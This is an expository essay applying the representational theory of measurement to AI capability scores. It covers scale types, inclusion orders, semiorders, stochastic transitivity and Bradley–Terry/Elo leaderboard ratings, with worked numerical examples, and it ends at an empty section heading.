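# The Representational Theory of Measurement Applied to AI Capability Scores

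## What it means for a number to represent something

The representational theory of measurement holds that numbers measure an attribute of things, such as length, weight or loudness, only when observable relations among the things match relations among the numbers. Mathematicians, philosophers and psychologists developed the theory mainly between 1950 and 1990, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, it remains the most influential mathematical theory of measurement. Whether numbers meet this condition has become a practical question in artificial intelligence, because developers and buyers compare models by scores, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) or a rating computed from users' votes.

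Anyone can add, average or divide AI capability scores, but the results may not describe anything about the systems' capabilities. For example, an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention and does not mark an absence of temperature.

### Rods and their numbers

A person with a box of straight, rigid rods and no ruler can lay two rods side by side, flush at one end, and see which reaches further at the other. They can also lay two rods end to end in a straight line and treat the result as one longer rod. The notation a ≿ b means that a is at least as long as b, and a ∘ b is the rod that results from laying a and b end to end, an operation measurement theorists call concatenation. The rods together with ≿ and ∘ form an *empirical relational structure*, which is a set of objects plus the relations that people can observe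 among them before anyone has assigned a number.

The real numbers have a structure of their own, with ≥ for order and + for combination. To measure length is to find a function φ that gives every rod a number so that, for all rods a and b,

a ≿ b if and only if φ(a) ≥ φ(b), and

φ(a ∘ b) = φ(a) + φ(b).

Such a function is called a *homomorphism*, or representation. It can assign the same number to two different rods, since they may be equally long. If it assigned a different number to every rod, it would be an isomorphism.

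Suppose the box holds rods a, b and c, with exact copies of each. Rod b reaches further than a, and c further than b. Laid end to end, a and b together reach exactly as far as c, and three copies of a reach exactly as far as two copies of b. Some assignments of numbers fit these observations and some do not:

| Numbers for a, b, c | Order of the rods | a ∘ b matches c | Three a's match two b's |
|---|---|---|---|
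| 2, 3, 4 | fits | fails (5 against 4) | fits (6 and 6) |
| 1, 2, 3 | fits | fits (3 and 3) | fails (3 against 4) |
| 2, 3, 5 | fits | fits (5 and 5) | fits (6 and 6) |
| 20, 30, 50 | fits | fits (50 and 50) | fits (60 and 60) |

Every assignment that fits all the observations has the form x, 1.5x, 2.5x. Only x remains open, and choosing x is choosing a unit.

Using addition to represent length is partly a convention. If the lengths 2, 3 and 5 are replaced by 2², 2³ and 2⁵, or 4, 8 and 32, the order stays the same, but laying objects end to end now corresponds to multiplication, since 4 × 8 = 32. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, point out that some system of numbers can always be found to match any finite set of objects with relations on it, so finding one is not an achievement in itself. A match is valuable when it uses simple, familiar relations such as ≥ and +,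 because people can then calculate with the numbers and learn something about the objects.

### Two theorems

A *representation theorem* is a proof that a homomorphism exists if the observed relations satisfy certain stated axioms. The simplest one concerns comparison alone and requires the relation to be connected, so that for any two objects a ≿ b or b ≿ a, and transitive, so that a ≿ b and b ≿ c together imply a ≿ c. Such a relation is a *weak order*. For a finite set, the proof constructs the homomorphism by assigning each object the number of distinct levels at or below it. If w is the longest of four rods, x and y tie, and z is the shortest, they get 3, 2, 2 and 1. If the relation is not connected, some pair of objects has no observed order, although any two numbers do. If it is not transitive, a might exceed b, b exceed c and c exceed a, but no three numbers can be ordered that way.

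These axioms are claims about the objects, and observation can refute them. In a new field, the theory is mainly useful for testing whether a set of scores counts as measurement. To do this, a researcher can look up which axioms the intended numbers presuppose and check whether the objects satisfy them.

A *uniqueness theorem* establishes which changes to the numbers, called *permissible transformations*, leave them representing the same relations. For a weak order, these include every strictly increasing function, and the numbers form an *ordinal scale*. The four rods could just as well be assigned 1000, 5, 5 and −7. With the first set of numbers, the average for w and z is 2, which equals the number for x. With the second, the average is 496.5 and the number for x is 5. The order of the rods therefore doesn't determine whether the average equals the number for x.

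Concatenation removes nearly all of this freedom. Squaring 2, 3 and 5 gives 4, 9 and 25, which keeps the order of the rods but breaks the addition, since 4 + 9 is 13. The only transformations that preserve both are multiplications by a positive constant, φ′ = αφ, such as the change from centimetres to inches. Rod c is two and a half times as long as rod a in either unit, so length has a *ratio scale*.

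The *interval scale* lies between the two, with both the unit and the zero free to vary: φ′ = αφ + β, with α positive. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. The ratio of the second to the first is 2 in Celsius but 1.36 in Fahrenheit, so it carries no information about the temperatures themselves, while the two gaps are equal on both scales. Counting is at the far end, and Suppes and Zinnes class it as an *absolute scale* because there is no unit or zero to choose when counting the people in a room.

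### From Helmholtz to *Foundations of Measurement*

Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, trace the modern theory to the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who in 1887 stated assumptions about ordering and combining objects and showed that they lead to an additive representation, unique except for the choice of unit. The mathematician Otto Hölder published improved axioms in 1901. The physicist Norman Campbell then concluded from the physics of his day that measurement from first principles, which he called fundamental, requires a physical operation like laying objects end to end, and that all other measures, such as density, are derived from quantities measured this way. Sensations offer no such operation. From 1932 to 1940 a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, which included Campbell, debated whether sensations could be measured at all, using a scale of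 loudness as its test case. Narens and Luce report that a majority declared fundamental measurement in psychology impossible, but the psychologist S. S. Stevens, co-author of the loudness scale, recalled only that the committee was deadlocked. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, responded by defining measurement broadly, as assigning numerals to objects or events by rule, and by sorting scales according to their permissible transformations into nominal (mere labels), ordinal, interval and ratio.

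From the 1950s, Patrick Suppes and others combined the study of axioms with the study of scale types. David Krantz, R. Duncan Luce, Suppes and Amos Tversky then set out the combined theory in *Foundations of Measurement*, published in three volumes between 1971 and 1990. In *Representational Measurement Theory*, Luce and Suppes describe the result as a position between Campbell and Stevens. The theory's founders agreed with Campbell that numbers need a basis in observed relations, but denied that concatenation is the only possible basis. They also rejected Stevens's view that any consistent rule will do. Philosophers still disagree about how to understand the theory, and Rizza (2025) argues that recent assessments have separated it from the scientific work that gave rise to it.

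The theory describes three main ways to assign numbers to objects. If the objects form a weak order, that ordering alone gives an ordinal scale. Concatenation, or joining objects together, gives a ratio scale if the joining operation satisfies further axioms. Conjoint structure, in which two factors together produce one ordered effect, can give an interval scale for each factor without concatenation. For example, the size of a reward and the delay before it together determine how much somebody wants it.

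### What evaluators record about AI models

People can see which of two rods is longer by laying them side by side, but evaluators first have to construct the relation between AI models from records of performance, and they have some choice in how they do so.

The most detailed record is a *response matrix*, a table with a row for each model and a column for each *item*, meaning one question or task in a benchmark. Each cell holds a 1 if the model solved the item and a 0 if it did not. Here is a tiny one:

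| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If "at least as capable as" means "solves at least as many items as", A ranks first with three items, and B and C tie with two each. If it means "solves every item that the other solves", A still ranks above B, but C can't be compared with either, because C solved item 4, which A and B missed, and missed two items that they both solved. The same matrix therefore gives two different empirical relational structures, and only the relation based on counting is a weak order.

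Luce and Suppes leave ability testing out of their survey because testers count a person's correct answers and adjust the count statistically to fit a population, but have supplied no axioms for the attribute the count is meant to measure. Most benchmark scores also start as counts of correct answers. Such a count measures how many items the model solved, and saying that it also measures capability is a further claim.

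Evaluators often publish only each model's average score on each test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses a table of accuracies, each between 0 and 1, for 4,395 models on 19 benchmarks from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. These averages don't show which items a model solved, and the same score can reflect different levels of performance on different tasks. One of the benchmarks is a collection of multiple-choice reasoning tasks with 2 to 19 options per question. The scoring software takes whichever letter the model rates most probable, so a model never leaves a question blank. Blind guessing would therefore score about 0.50 on a task with two options and about 0.05 on a task with nineteen. A score of 0.50 would be no better than chance on the first task but well above chance on the second.

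Some tables have more dimensions. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) reports scores by scenario, such as a type of question answering, and by metric, such as accuracy. *Branching Out* (2025) draws the results for Llama 2 70B as a tree in which scores at the leaves combine into broader constructs further up. Each combination uses arithmetic, so it assumes a scale type for the scores being combined.

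Head-to-head votes are a third kind of record. On public voting sites, a user types a request, sees answers from two models and picks the better one. The site then calculates a win rate for each pair of models, such as A beating B in 60 of 100 votes. An evaluator can record only which model won the majority, which gives a comparison much like the one between rods, or can also record the size of the majority. Results of 60 to 40 against one model and 90 to 10 against another give more information than two wins, and might support a richer scale if the win rates fit together in the right way.

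Luce and Suppes call an empirical structure a drastic reduction of the whole experimental activity. For a language model, these records omit the wording of the prompt, the number of attempts and the tools available to the model, any of which may change which model does better.

### Perrier's proposal for AI

The most direct attempt to apply the theory to AI is Elija Perrier's *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It takes AI systems as the objects and "is at least as capable as", on a set of tasks T, as the relation. In the notation used for rods, a representation is then a function φ with s₁ ≿ s₂ on T if and only if φ(s₁) ≥ φ(s₂). Perrier suggests that if the relation proved transitive and consistent across repeated tests, somebody might prove that an ordinal or an interval scale exists. The ordinal scale follows from the theorem on weak orders if every pair of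 systems is also comparable, but an interval scale needs structure beyond order. Perrier acknowledges this elsewhere by tying the type of scale to the strength of the axioms.

The proposal would require anyone making a claim about a measured property of an AI system to declare the empirical objects, the numerical structure, the function from the objects to that structure, and the transformations that preserve the claim's meaning. If someone claims that a model scoring 80 is twice as capable as a model scoring 40, but declares that any increasing transformation is allowed, then the scores can be squared to 6,400 and 1,600, and the ratio changes from two to four. The claim requires a ratio scale of capability, and the declaration would show that the scores are not on one.

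Perrier also sorts AI measurements by Stevens's types:

| Scale type | Permissible transformations | Perrier's example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one relabelling | the type of architecture, such as Transformer |
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function | a model's place on a leaderboard |
| Interval | a positive multiple plus a constant | a hypothetical capability score from item response theory |
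| Ratio | a positive multiple | training time, energy use, parameter count |

The ratio-scale examples all measure a model's size or what it consumed, not a capability. Perrier describes the interval example as hypothetical, and it is also contested. Item response theory uses statistical models to estimate a test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) describes an objection, dating back to 1975, that any increasing transformation of the fitted abilities gives an equally valid model. If the objection is right, the capability score is ordinal and belongs one row higher in the table.

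Since a model may answer the same question differently on different runs, Perrier sketches a version in which each system has a probability distribution of results on a task instead of a single result. One system then ranks above another if it is at least as likely to reach every threshold, which statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance. This relation easily leaves pairs of systems unranked. For example, a system that always scores 50 is more likely to score at least 50 than a system that scores 40 half the time and 70 the other half, but it is less likely to score at least 60, so neither ranks above the other.

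The paper proposes a research programme and does not test its axioms on data. Perrier acknowledges that much remains open, including which scale type suits which attribute. Some of the difficulties concern the objects being measured. A rod keeps its length between comparisons, but a developer can train a model further between two tests, and outsiders who see only a proprietary model's outputs may be unable to tell. A ranking that is stable on one kind of input may not hold on another. Perrier also doubts that purely axiomatic methods will be flexible enough for systems this complex, and wants to use statistical models of hidden traits alongside them.

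The remaining questions are about the relation itself, namely whether the tasks in T belong to one domain and what happens to the ordering when A does better than B on some tasks and worse on others. Perrier answers that a single linear scale of capability might not exist, and that partial or multidimensional orderings may have to replace it.

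## What a single benchmark score puts in order

If "more capable" means "scores higher on this benchmark", the models form a weak order whatever the benchmark contains, because their scores do. Giner (2023), in *An Intrinsic Framework of Information Retrieval Evaluation Measures*, states that every measure of search engine results creates its own ordering, in which one result ranks at or above another exactly when its number is at least as large. The measure is therefore an ordinal scale for that ordering. The same proof applies to a benchmark that scores each model by the number of letters in its name. An evaluator who orders models this way has defined the order from the numbers, so they have not tested whether the numbers represent anything.

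A test of the axioms needs a relation that people can observe without the score and that could turn out to violate them. Luce and Suppes expect numerical representation to work where people have a clear sense of "greater than", as they do with rods. For AI models, one candidate is people's choices in separate pairwise comparisons. Some programmers might use models A and B on the same jobs for a week and choose one to keep, while others compare B with C, and others C with A. The choices could form a cycle, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A, which would violate transitivity. Another candidate is the order given by a new benchmark from different writers. Each benchmark orders the models transitively by definition, but the two orders may disagree. If they agree, that is some evidence that both depend on the models and not just on one set of questions.

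### An order without weights

A response matrix contains one order that requires no decision about how to add up the items. In this *inclusion order*, one model ranks at or above another if it solved every item the other solved. The order is always transitive but can leave pairs of models unranked.

Suppose that on a ten-item benchmark, model A solves items 1 to 6 and model B solves items 4 to 10. B leads by 7 to 6. If items 1 to 3 count double, perhaps because they are harder, A leads by 9 to 7. The response matrix is the same under both weightings. Inclusion doesn't rank the two models, because each solves items that the other fails.

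Rankings by inclusion, where one model solved everything the other solved, are the only ones that hold under all positive weights. If A solved everything that B solved, A's total contains every term in B's total, so no choice of positive weights can put B ahead. If B solved even one item that A missed, an evaluator can put B ahead by giving that item more weight than all the others together. Any ranking beyond inclusion therefore depends partly on the weights, including the equal weights of an ordinary percentage.

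Inclusion ranks few pairs of models in practice. Suppose a weak model solved 500 items, and a much stronger model has an independent 99 per cent chance of solving each of them. The chance that the stronger model solves all 500 is 0.99 to the power 500, or about 0.7 per cent. Inclusion would rank most pairs only if the items had a fixed order of difficulty and every model that solved an item also solved all the easier ones, as a Guttman scale requires. Comparing models task by task instead of item by item leaves similar gaps in the ranking.

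*BenchScope* (2026) illustrates how much the weights matter on real data, using a composite ranking of thousands of models on six equally weighted benchmarks. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, give almost the same information, so the composite in effect counts it twice. Removing MMLU-Pro dropped the leading model to fourth place and moved 1,477 models by more than 100 places. But the ranking as a whole changed little, with a Kendall's tau of 0.946 against the original. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs ordered the same way in both rankings minus the share ordered oppositely, so the two rankings agree on about 97 per cent of pairs. Moderate changes to the weights replaced the leader 19 per cent of the time. The leader under equal weights was only 441st of 4,576 models on MATH, one of the six benchmarks. Such a ranking is fairly stable overall but a poor guide to which model is best.

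### When ties stop being transitive

Scores also rank a model at 73.1 per cent ahead of one at 73.0, although a different draw of questions could easily reverse them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) reports that the best systems have nearly identical scores on many widely used benchmarks. An evaluator might therefore count one model as better only when the gap is larger than chance would explain, and call the rest ties. Unlike equal lengths, these ties aren't transitive, because model A can tie with B and B with C while A is better than C.

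Take a benchmark of 1,000 items on which three models score 70, 73 and 76 per cent. If the models' errors are independent, the standard error of the gap between the scores 70 and 73 is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 1000 + 0.73 × 0.27 / 1000) ≈ 0.020,

or 2.0 percentage points. By the usual 95 per cent standard, a gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, which is about 3.9 points here and for the other two pairs. The model at 70 therefore ties with the model at 73, and the model at 73 ties with the model at 76, but the gap of 6 points between 70 and 76 is significant. In a weak order, two things that tie with a third must tie with each other, so this relation is not a weak order.

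The psychologist R. Duncan Luce met the same problem in the theory of preference. Economists generally assumed that indifference is transitive, but Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, objected that people can't discriminate perfectly between things they value. In his example, a person prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Between those cups are 399 others, each with one hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The person can't taste the difference between any cup and the next, so is indifferent between them, but still prefers the first cup to the last.

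Luce called the resulting structure a *semiorder*. Write a P b for "a is clearly better than b". In a semiorder:

- nothing is clearly better than itself;
- if a P b and c P d, then a P d or c P b;
- if a P b and b P c, then for any d, either a P d or d P c.

Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that a relation P on a finite set satisfies these conditions exactly when each element can be assigned a number so that a P b holds if and only if a's number exceeds b's by more than some fixed margin. The three models' scores of 70, 73 and 76 satisfy this with a margin of 3.9.

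Scores can always be ordered, but benchmark data can violate the conditions for a semiorder. Suppose two developers each have an old model that scores 70 per cent and a new one that scores 73 on the same 1,000 items. A developer's two models probably succeed and fail on mostly the same items. If the new one solves 70 items that the old one misses, and misses 40 that the old one solves, they disagree on only 110 items. The margin for that pair then shrinks to about 2.0 points, and the new model is clearly better. Models from different developers may disagree on about 400 items, so their margin stays near 3.9 points, and each new model ties with the other developer's old one. Let a and b be one developer's new and old models, and c and d the other's. Then a P b and c P d hold, but neither a P d nor c P b does, and no rating with a single margin can represent those four results.

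Tests on real rankings suggest that redrawing a benchmark's questions at random mainly reorders systems whose scores are nearly tied. *Pander Score* (2026) ranks models by sycophancy, meaning how far they defer to a user's beliefs. In conversation, 138 pairs of models had significantly different scores. The paper redrew the test's 349 propositions at random, with repeats allowed, and an average of 137.9 of those pairs kept their order. Only statistically tied neighbours changed places. *MS MARCO* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) resampled the questions behind a search-engine leaderboard 1,000 times. The leader kept first place in 72.7 per cent of the trials and never fell below third, while the fourth-placed system stayed fourth in only 47 per cent.

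### Search engines and equal differences

Evaluators usually want more than an order. They average scores over many questions and say that one model's lead is larger than another's. Researchers in information retrieval, the field that studies search engines, have applied the theory's axioms to such averages and argued over the result since 2017.

Reciprocal rank is a common measure in information retrieval. A results page scores 1/d if its first relevant document is in position d, and 0 if it has no relevant document. Researchers average these scores over many queries to compare search engines. Averaging presupposes that equal differences between scores represent equal differences in what the scores measure.

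The axioms for such steps concern a *difference structure*, in which people can compare the gap between a and b, written Δ(a,b), with the gap between c and d. The gaps must form a weak order, and reversing two gaps must reverse their order. Gaps that lie end to end must combine consistently, so that if Δ(a,b) is at most Δ(a′,b′) and Δ(b,c) is at most Δ(b′,c′), then Δ(a,c) is at most Δ(a′,c′). Finally, *solvability* requires that whenever one gap is smaller than another, for each end of the larger gap, some object inside it lies exactly the smaller distance from that end. If all the axioms hold, a representation theorem shows that there are numbers φ such that Δ(a,b) is at least Δ(c,d) if and only if φ(a) − φ(b) ≥ φ(c) − φ(d), and a uniqueness theorem shows that these numbers form an interval scale.

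Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr argue in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022) that reciprocal rank and many other common measures fail solvability. With pages of three documents, reciprocal rank takes only the values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 0. The gap between 1/2 and 1/3 is 1/6, so solvability would require a page that scores 1/6 below the top, at 5/6, but no page has that score. With finitely many pages, solvability requires the possible scores to be evenly spaced.

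They conclude that averages of reciprocal rank are not *meaningful*. In measurement theory, this means that a statement's truth can change when someone replaces the numbers with others that the scale type permits. If reciprocal rank is only ordinal, any increasing function is permitted, including one that spaces the four values evenly:

| First relevant document | Reciprocal rank | Evenly spaced |
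|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Position 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Position 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| None on the page | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that on three queries engine X has its first relevant document in positions 1, 3 and 3, and engine Y has it in position 2 every time. X averages 0.56 by reciprocal rank and Y averages 0.50. With even spacing, X still averages 0.56 but Y averages 0.67, which reverses their order. Y has the higher median in both columns, because comparing medians depends only on the order of the scores. Ferrante and colleagues propose replacing each raw score with its place in the list of possible scores before averaging, as in the right-hand column.

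Alistair Moffat, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, rejected both the diagnosis and the remedy. *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (Moffat, 2022) gives the example of a university that pays its four ranks of professor $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The ranks are only ordinal and the salaries are unevenly spaced, but the Provost can still work out the average salary, because it is an average of dollar amounts, not ranks. In the same way, Moffat argues, researchers may average the scores of results pages if they have a reason for each page's number that comes from outside the data, such as evidence about what users want.

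Moffat (2023), in *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data*, adds that an interval scale is like a ruler, in that objects can lie anywhere along it and there need not be one at every mark. Moffat even regards the scores as a ratio scale, since a useless page scores zero. In Moffat's view, respacing the scores replaces one account of what users value with another that nobody has defended. The dispute had already affected peer review by November 2022, when the organisers of a European information retrieval conference asked senior reviewers to check papers against guidelines. These said that averages require an interval scale and that reciprocal rank is hard to interpret as an interval scale.

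Ferrante and colleagues replied that Moffat had confused meaningfulness with making sense. Having a good reason to choose certain numbers doesn't give them the properties of a scale, and solvability is one of the axioms that define an interval scale. They held that even the professors' salaries are not an interval scale and that no one can compute their mean. They also denied that respacing discards the user's point of view, since respacing keeps the original measure's order of pages.

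Moffat has the better case on salaries. Dollars can be added whether or not any professor earns $800, so the dollar scale exists independently of the four ranks. The usefulness of a results page has no such scale until someone observes one. Moffat imagines a market study in which users value a page at 1 cent if the first relevant document is in position 1, half a cent if it is in position 2, and so on. The case for averaging reciprocal rank depends on what a real study would find.

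Solvability is also stronger than a representation requires. If users compared the gaps between the four kinds of page and their judgments always matched reciprocal rank, the pages would still fail solvability, but the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 0 would represent the judgments. So would 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, or 1, 0.5, 0.45 and 0, because the judgments only require the value for position 3 to lie between 0.25 and 0.5. An engine that always puts its first relevant document in position 3 would average 0.3 or 0.45, depending on which of these last two sets the evaluator picks. An engine that puts it in position 1 on one query out of three and finds nothing on the others would average 0.33 with either set. Differences can be measured even when the spacing is uneven, but with so few objects the order of the gaps may not settle which average is higher.

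Craswell and colleagues, who ran the MS MARCO leaderboards, had taken a middle position a year before this exchange. They accepted that nobody has reason to assume reciprocal rank is an interval scale, and that averaging it may be inappropriate. But they argued that it measures the relevance users perceive, so the difference structure belongs to states of perceived relevance. On this view, it doesn't matter whether any three-document page scores 5/6. They proposed studying real users and building measures in which a step of 0.1 always represents the same change in value to those users.

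They also tested whether the problem affects results by randomly splitting the queries in half 100 times and checking whether both halves gave the same verdict on each pair of systems. The halves agreed more than 90 per cent of the time with average reciprocal rank, under each of four significance tests, but only about 80 per cent of the time with medians. This is good evidence that averages are repeatable, and it counts against the advice to use medians. It is weaker evidence that averages are meaningful, because badly spaced numbers would be equally badly spaced in both halves.

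When an AI benchmark scores each item right or wrong, the difficulty is deciding how much one item counts against another, as in the example where items 1 to 3 counted double. The spacing between scores within an item is not a problem, because there are only two possible scores and any increasing change to two numbers amounts to a change of unit and zero. Partial credit makes spacing a problem again, because a grader who gives half marks has decided that half an answer lies midway between failure and success.

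### When the questions change

A single score can't show whether a benchmark's ranking of models would hold on new questions. In *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, a 2026 workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Paul predicts that a new version of a benchmark will preserve rankings if it keeps the structure of the questions, and that scores will collapse if it doesn't. Across 264,761 paraphrased questions, rankings within a cohort of models held, with a Kendall's tau above 0.9, meaning that more than 95 per cent of pairs kept their order. Scores fell on benchmarks with new kinds of problems. Between the second and third versions of ARC-AGI, a series of abstract reasoning tests, the score fell from 84.6 to 0.37 per cent. Between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which both ask models to repair real software, it fell from 93.9 to 77.8 per cent,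 but the ranking stayed the same.

The surviving order is an empirical finding, because the definition of a score doesn't guarantee that two sets of questions will rank models the same way. It supports treating the scores as ordinal within such a cohort, but comparing the gaps between scores needs separate support. Suppose three models score 94, 90 and 80 on one test and 78, 60 and 55 on its successor. The order holds, but the larger gap has moved from the bottom pair to the top pair, so these results don't show which difference in capability is larger. Fitting a common scale to many benchmarks doesn't make the numbers easier to interpret. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits such a scale and acknowledges that it is unclear what a "capabilities score" of 3 means.

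Even the order can depend on the kind of rewording. *FormInv* (2026) ranks nine models by how often they fail on reworded mathematics problems. When the rewording changed the order of a comparison, GPT-4o tied for first place with no failures and Claude Sonnet came seventh, failing 16.7 per cent of the time. When the rewording spelled out a definition, Sonnet came third and GPT-4o seventh. Kendall's tau between pairs of rewording types ranged from 0.06 to 0.84 on a sample of 50 problems, although the most extreme reversals came from the two smallest groups, with 24 and 26 items. These rankings are of sensitivity to wording and Paul's are of scores, so the results are compatible. Paul also found two models that both scored 100 per cent but differed about fortyfold in sensitivity to paraphrase.

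Agreement within a cohort may also fail to extend to models with different training. *On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models* attributes the stability of rankings to distortions that affect every model alike. For example, a flawed question that lowers every model's score by two points leaves the order intact. But a model that saw the questions during training gains points that other models don't. Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that the same test can support different conclusions about systems with different training histories, so a score supports a claim about a system's capability only after someone has validated the benchmark for that system.

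## Cycles and stochastic transitivity in head-to-head comparisons

Benchmark scores always put models in an order, but head-to-head votes can form a cycle in which model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60 votes to 40. Public leaderboards convert head-to-head votes into a rating for each model, and readers compare both the order of the ratings and the gaps between them. Whether the votes justify either comparison depends on how the win rates for different pairs of models relate to each other.

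Voters disagree, and the same voter may choose differently on different prompts, so the relevant conditions concern probabilities. Let p(AB) be the probability that A beats B in a single comparison. If voters can't declare a tie, p(BA) equals 1 − p(AB). An evaluator estimates these probabilities from vote shares.

### Four conditions on win rates

Statisticians have adapted the axiom of transitivity to probabilities in several ways, called *stochastic transitivity*. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) defines weak, moderate and strong versions. Each applies to any three models A, B and C where A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time. The linear version applies to all the models at once. In the table, s is a rating for each model, and F equals 1/2 when two ratings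 are the same and rises with the gap between them.

| Condition | Requirement | If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60%, A must beat C |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | p(AC) ≥ 1/2 | at least 50% of the time |
| Moderate | p(AC) ≥ the smaller of p(AB) and p(BC) | at least 60% |
| Strong | p(AC) ≥ the larger of p(AB) and p(BC) | at least 70% |
| Linear | p(AC) = F(s_A − s_C), and likewise for every pair | more than 70%, by an amount that depends on F |

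Win rates that satisfy one of these conditions also satisfy those above it in the table.

The weak condition supports only a ranking. If "at least as good as" means "wins at least half the time against", every pair is comparable and the weak condition makes the relation transitive. The relation is therefore a weak order, so an ordinal scale exists. But A can rank above B and still win less often than B against C.

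Strong stochastic transitivity holds exactly when any model A that beats a model B at least half the time also does at least as well as B against every other model. This matters for leaderboards that rank models by their win rate against one fixed baseline, because if the condition fails, the ranking can change with the choice of baseline.

The moderate condition holds in rating systems that account for how similar two models are. Suppose p(AB) is F applied to the gap in ratings divided by a distance d(AB), which is small for models that answer alike. A given gap in ratings then produces more consistent results between similar models than between dissimilar ones. If A, B and C rank in that order, the gap from A to C is the sum of the other two gaps, and the distance from A to C is at most the sum of the other two distances. The ratio for A and C is therefore at least the smaller of the other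 two ratios, which is the moderate condition.

The linear condition gives ratings whose differences determine the win rates. It is a version of the difference structure that researchers applied to search-engine scores, but here win rates order the gaps. The gap between A and B is at least as large as the gap between C and D exactly when p(AB) ≥ p(CD). An evaluator can test the condition without knowing F. If A beats B, B beats C, D beats E and E beats G, each 70 per cent of the time, then under the condition A must beat C exactly as often as D beats G.

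### The Bradley–Terry test on three models

Most leaderboards built on votes choose a particular F. In the Bradley–Terry model, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952,

p(AB) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

The Rasch model of test results has the same form, with an item in place of one competitor. An equivalent statement is that the odds of A beating B, p(AB)/p(BA), equal e^(s_A) divided by e^(s_B). Multiplying the odds for A against B, B against C and C against A cancels every rating and leaves 1:

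[p(AB)/p(BA)] × [p(BC)/p(CB)] × [p(CA)/p(AC)] = 1,

or

p(AB) p(BC) p(CA) = p(AC) p(CB) p(BA).

This equation no longer contains the ratings, so an evaluator can check it from win rates alone. If it holds for every triple, and every pair has a known win rate strictly between 0 and 1, then some set of Bradley–Terry ratings reproduces all the win rates.

Suppose A beats B 70 per cent of the time and B beats C 70 per cent of the time, so the odds are 7 to 3, or 2.33, in each case. For the rating to hold, the odds of A beating C must be 2.33 × 2.33, or 5.44, which is a win rate of 84.5 per cent. If A actually beats C 60 per cent of the time, the left side of the equation is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.196 and the right side is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.054. The ranking A, B, C still holds because A beats C more often than not, but the rating does not fit these win rates. The moderate and strong conditions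 also fail, since both require A to beat C at least 70 per cent of the time.

The equation also tests the choice of F. The older Thurstone model uses the normal distribution and predicts 85.3 per cent in this example. A win rate of 78 per cent would satisfy the strong condition but fit neither formula, although some other F could fit all three results. Distinguishing 84.5 from 85.3 per cent would take thousands of votes, so in practice the choice between the two formulas is mostly a matter of convenience.

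Adding the same number to every Bradley–Terry rating changes no win rate, so the zero is arbitrary. The unit is also a convention. The voting site Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) multiplies the fitted ratings by 400 and adds 1,000 to make them look like chess ratings, a change it describes as purely cosmetic. On the usual chess scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and a 147-point lead means a 70 per cent win rate.

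### Elo ratings and the choice of matches

Chess federations compute such ratings one game at a time with the Elo system. After A plays B, A's rating changes by

η × (result − predicted probability that A wins),

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and η sets the size of the step. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. If A keeps winning more often than the ratings predict, A's rating rises until the prediction catches up.

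*Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) studies what happens when win rates don't fit any set of ratings. It proves that if the win rates and the chance that each pair meets stay constant, and matches connect all the players, there is exactly one set of ratings at which no player's rating is expected to change. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the results at once gives the same ratings. But if the win rates violate the Bradley–Terry equation, at least two schedules of matches give different final ratings.

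The example with win rates of 70, 70 and 60 per cent shows how large the effect can be. The table gives the final ratings on the chess scale, with C's set to zero:

| Matches played | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C only | 294 | 147 | 0 |
| A–C and B–C only | 70 | 147 | 0 |
| A–B and A–C only | 70 | −77 | 0 |
| All three pairs equally often | 145 | 72 | 0 |

In the second row, B is rated above A, although A would beat B 70 per cent of the time if they met. In the third row, C is rated above B, although B would beat C 70 per cent of the time. Ratings can come out in the wrong order even when there are no cycles, if win rates aren't additive and some pairs rarely or never meet.

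Many pairs of models on voting sites are never compared directly. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, analysed 1,374,996 comparisons of 129 models from Chatbot Arena. These covered 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs, so the leaderboard's implied results for more than half of the pairs depended on the assumption that rating differences add up.

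### How consistent prompts can produce a cycle

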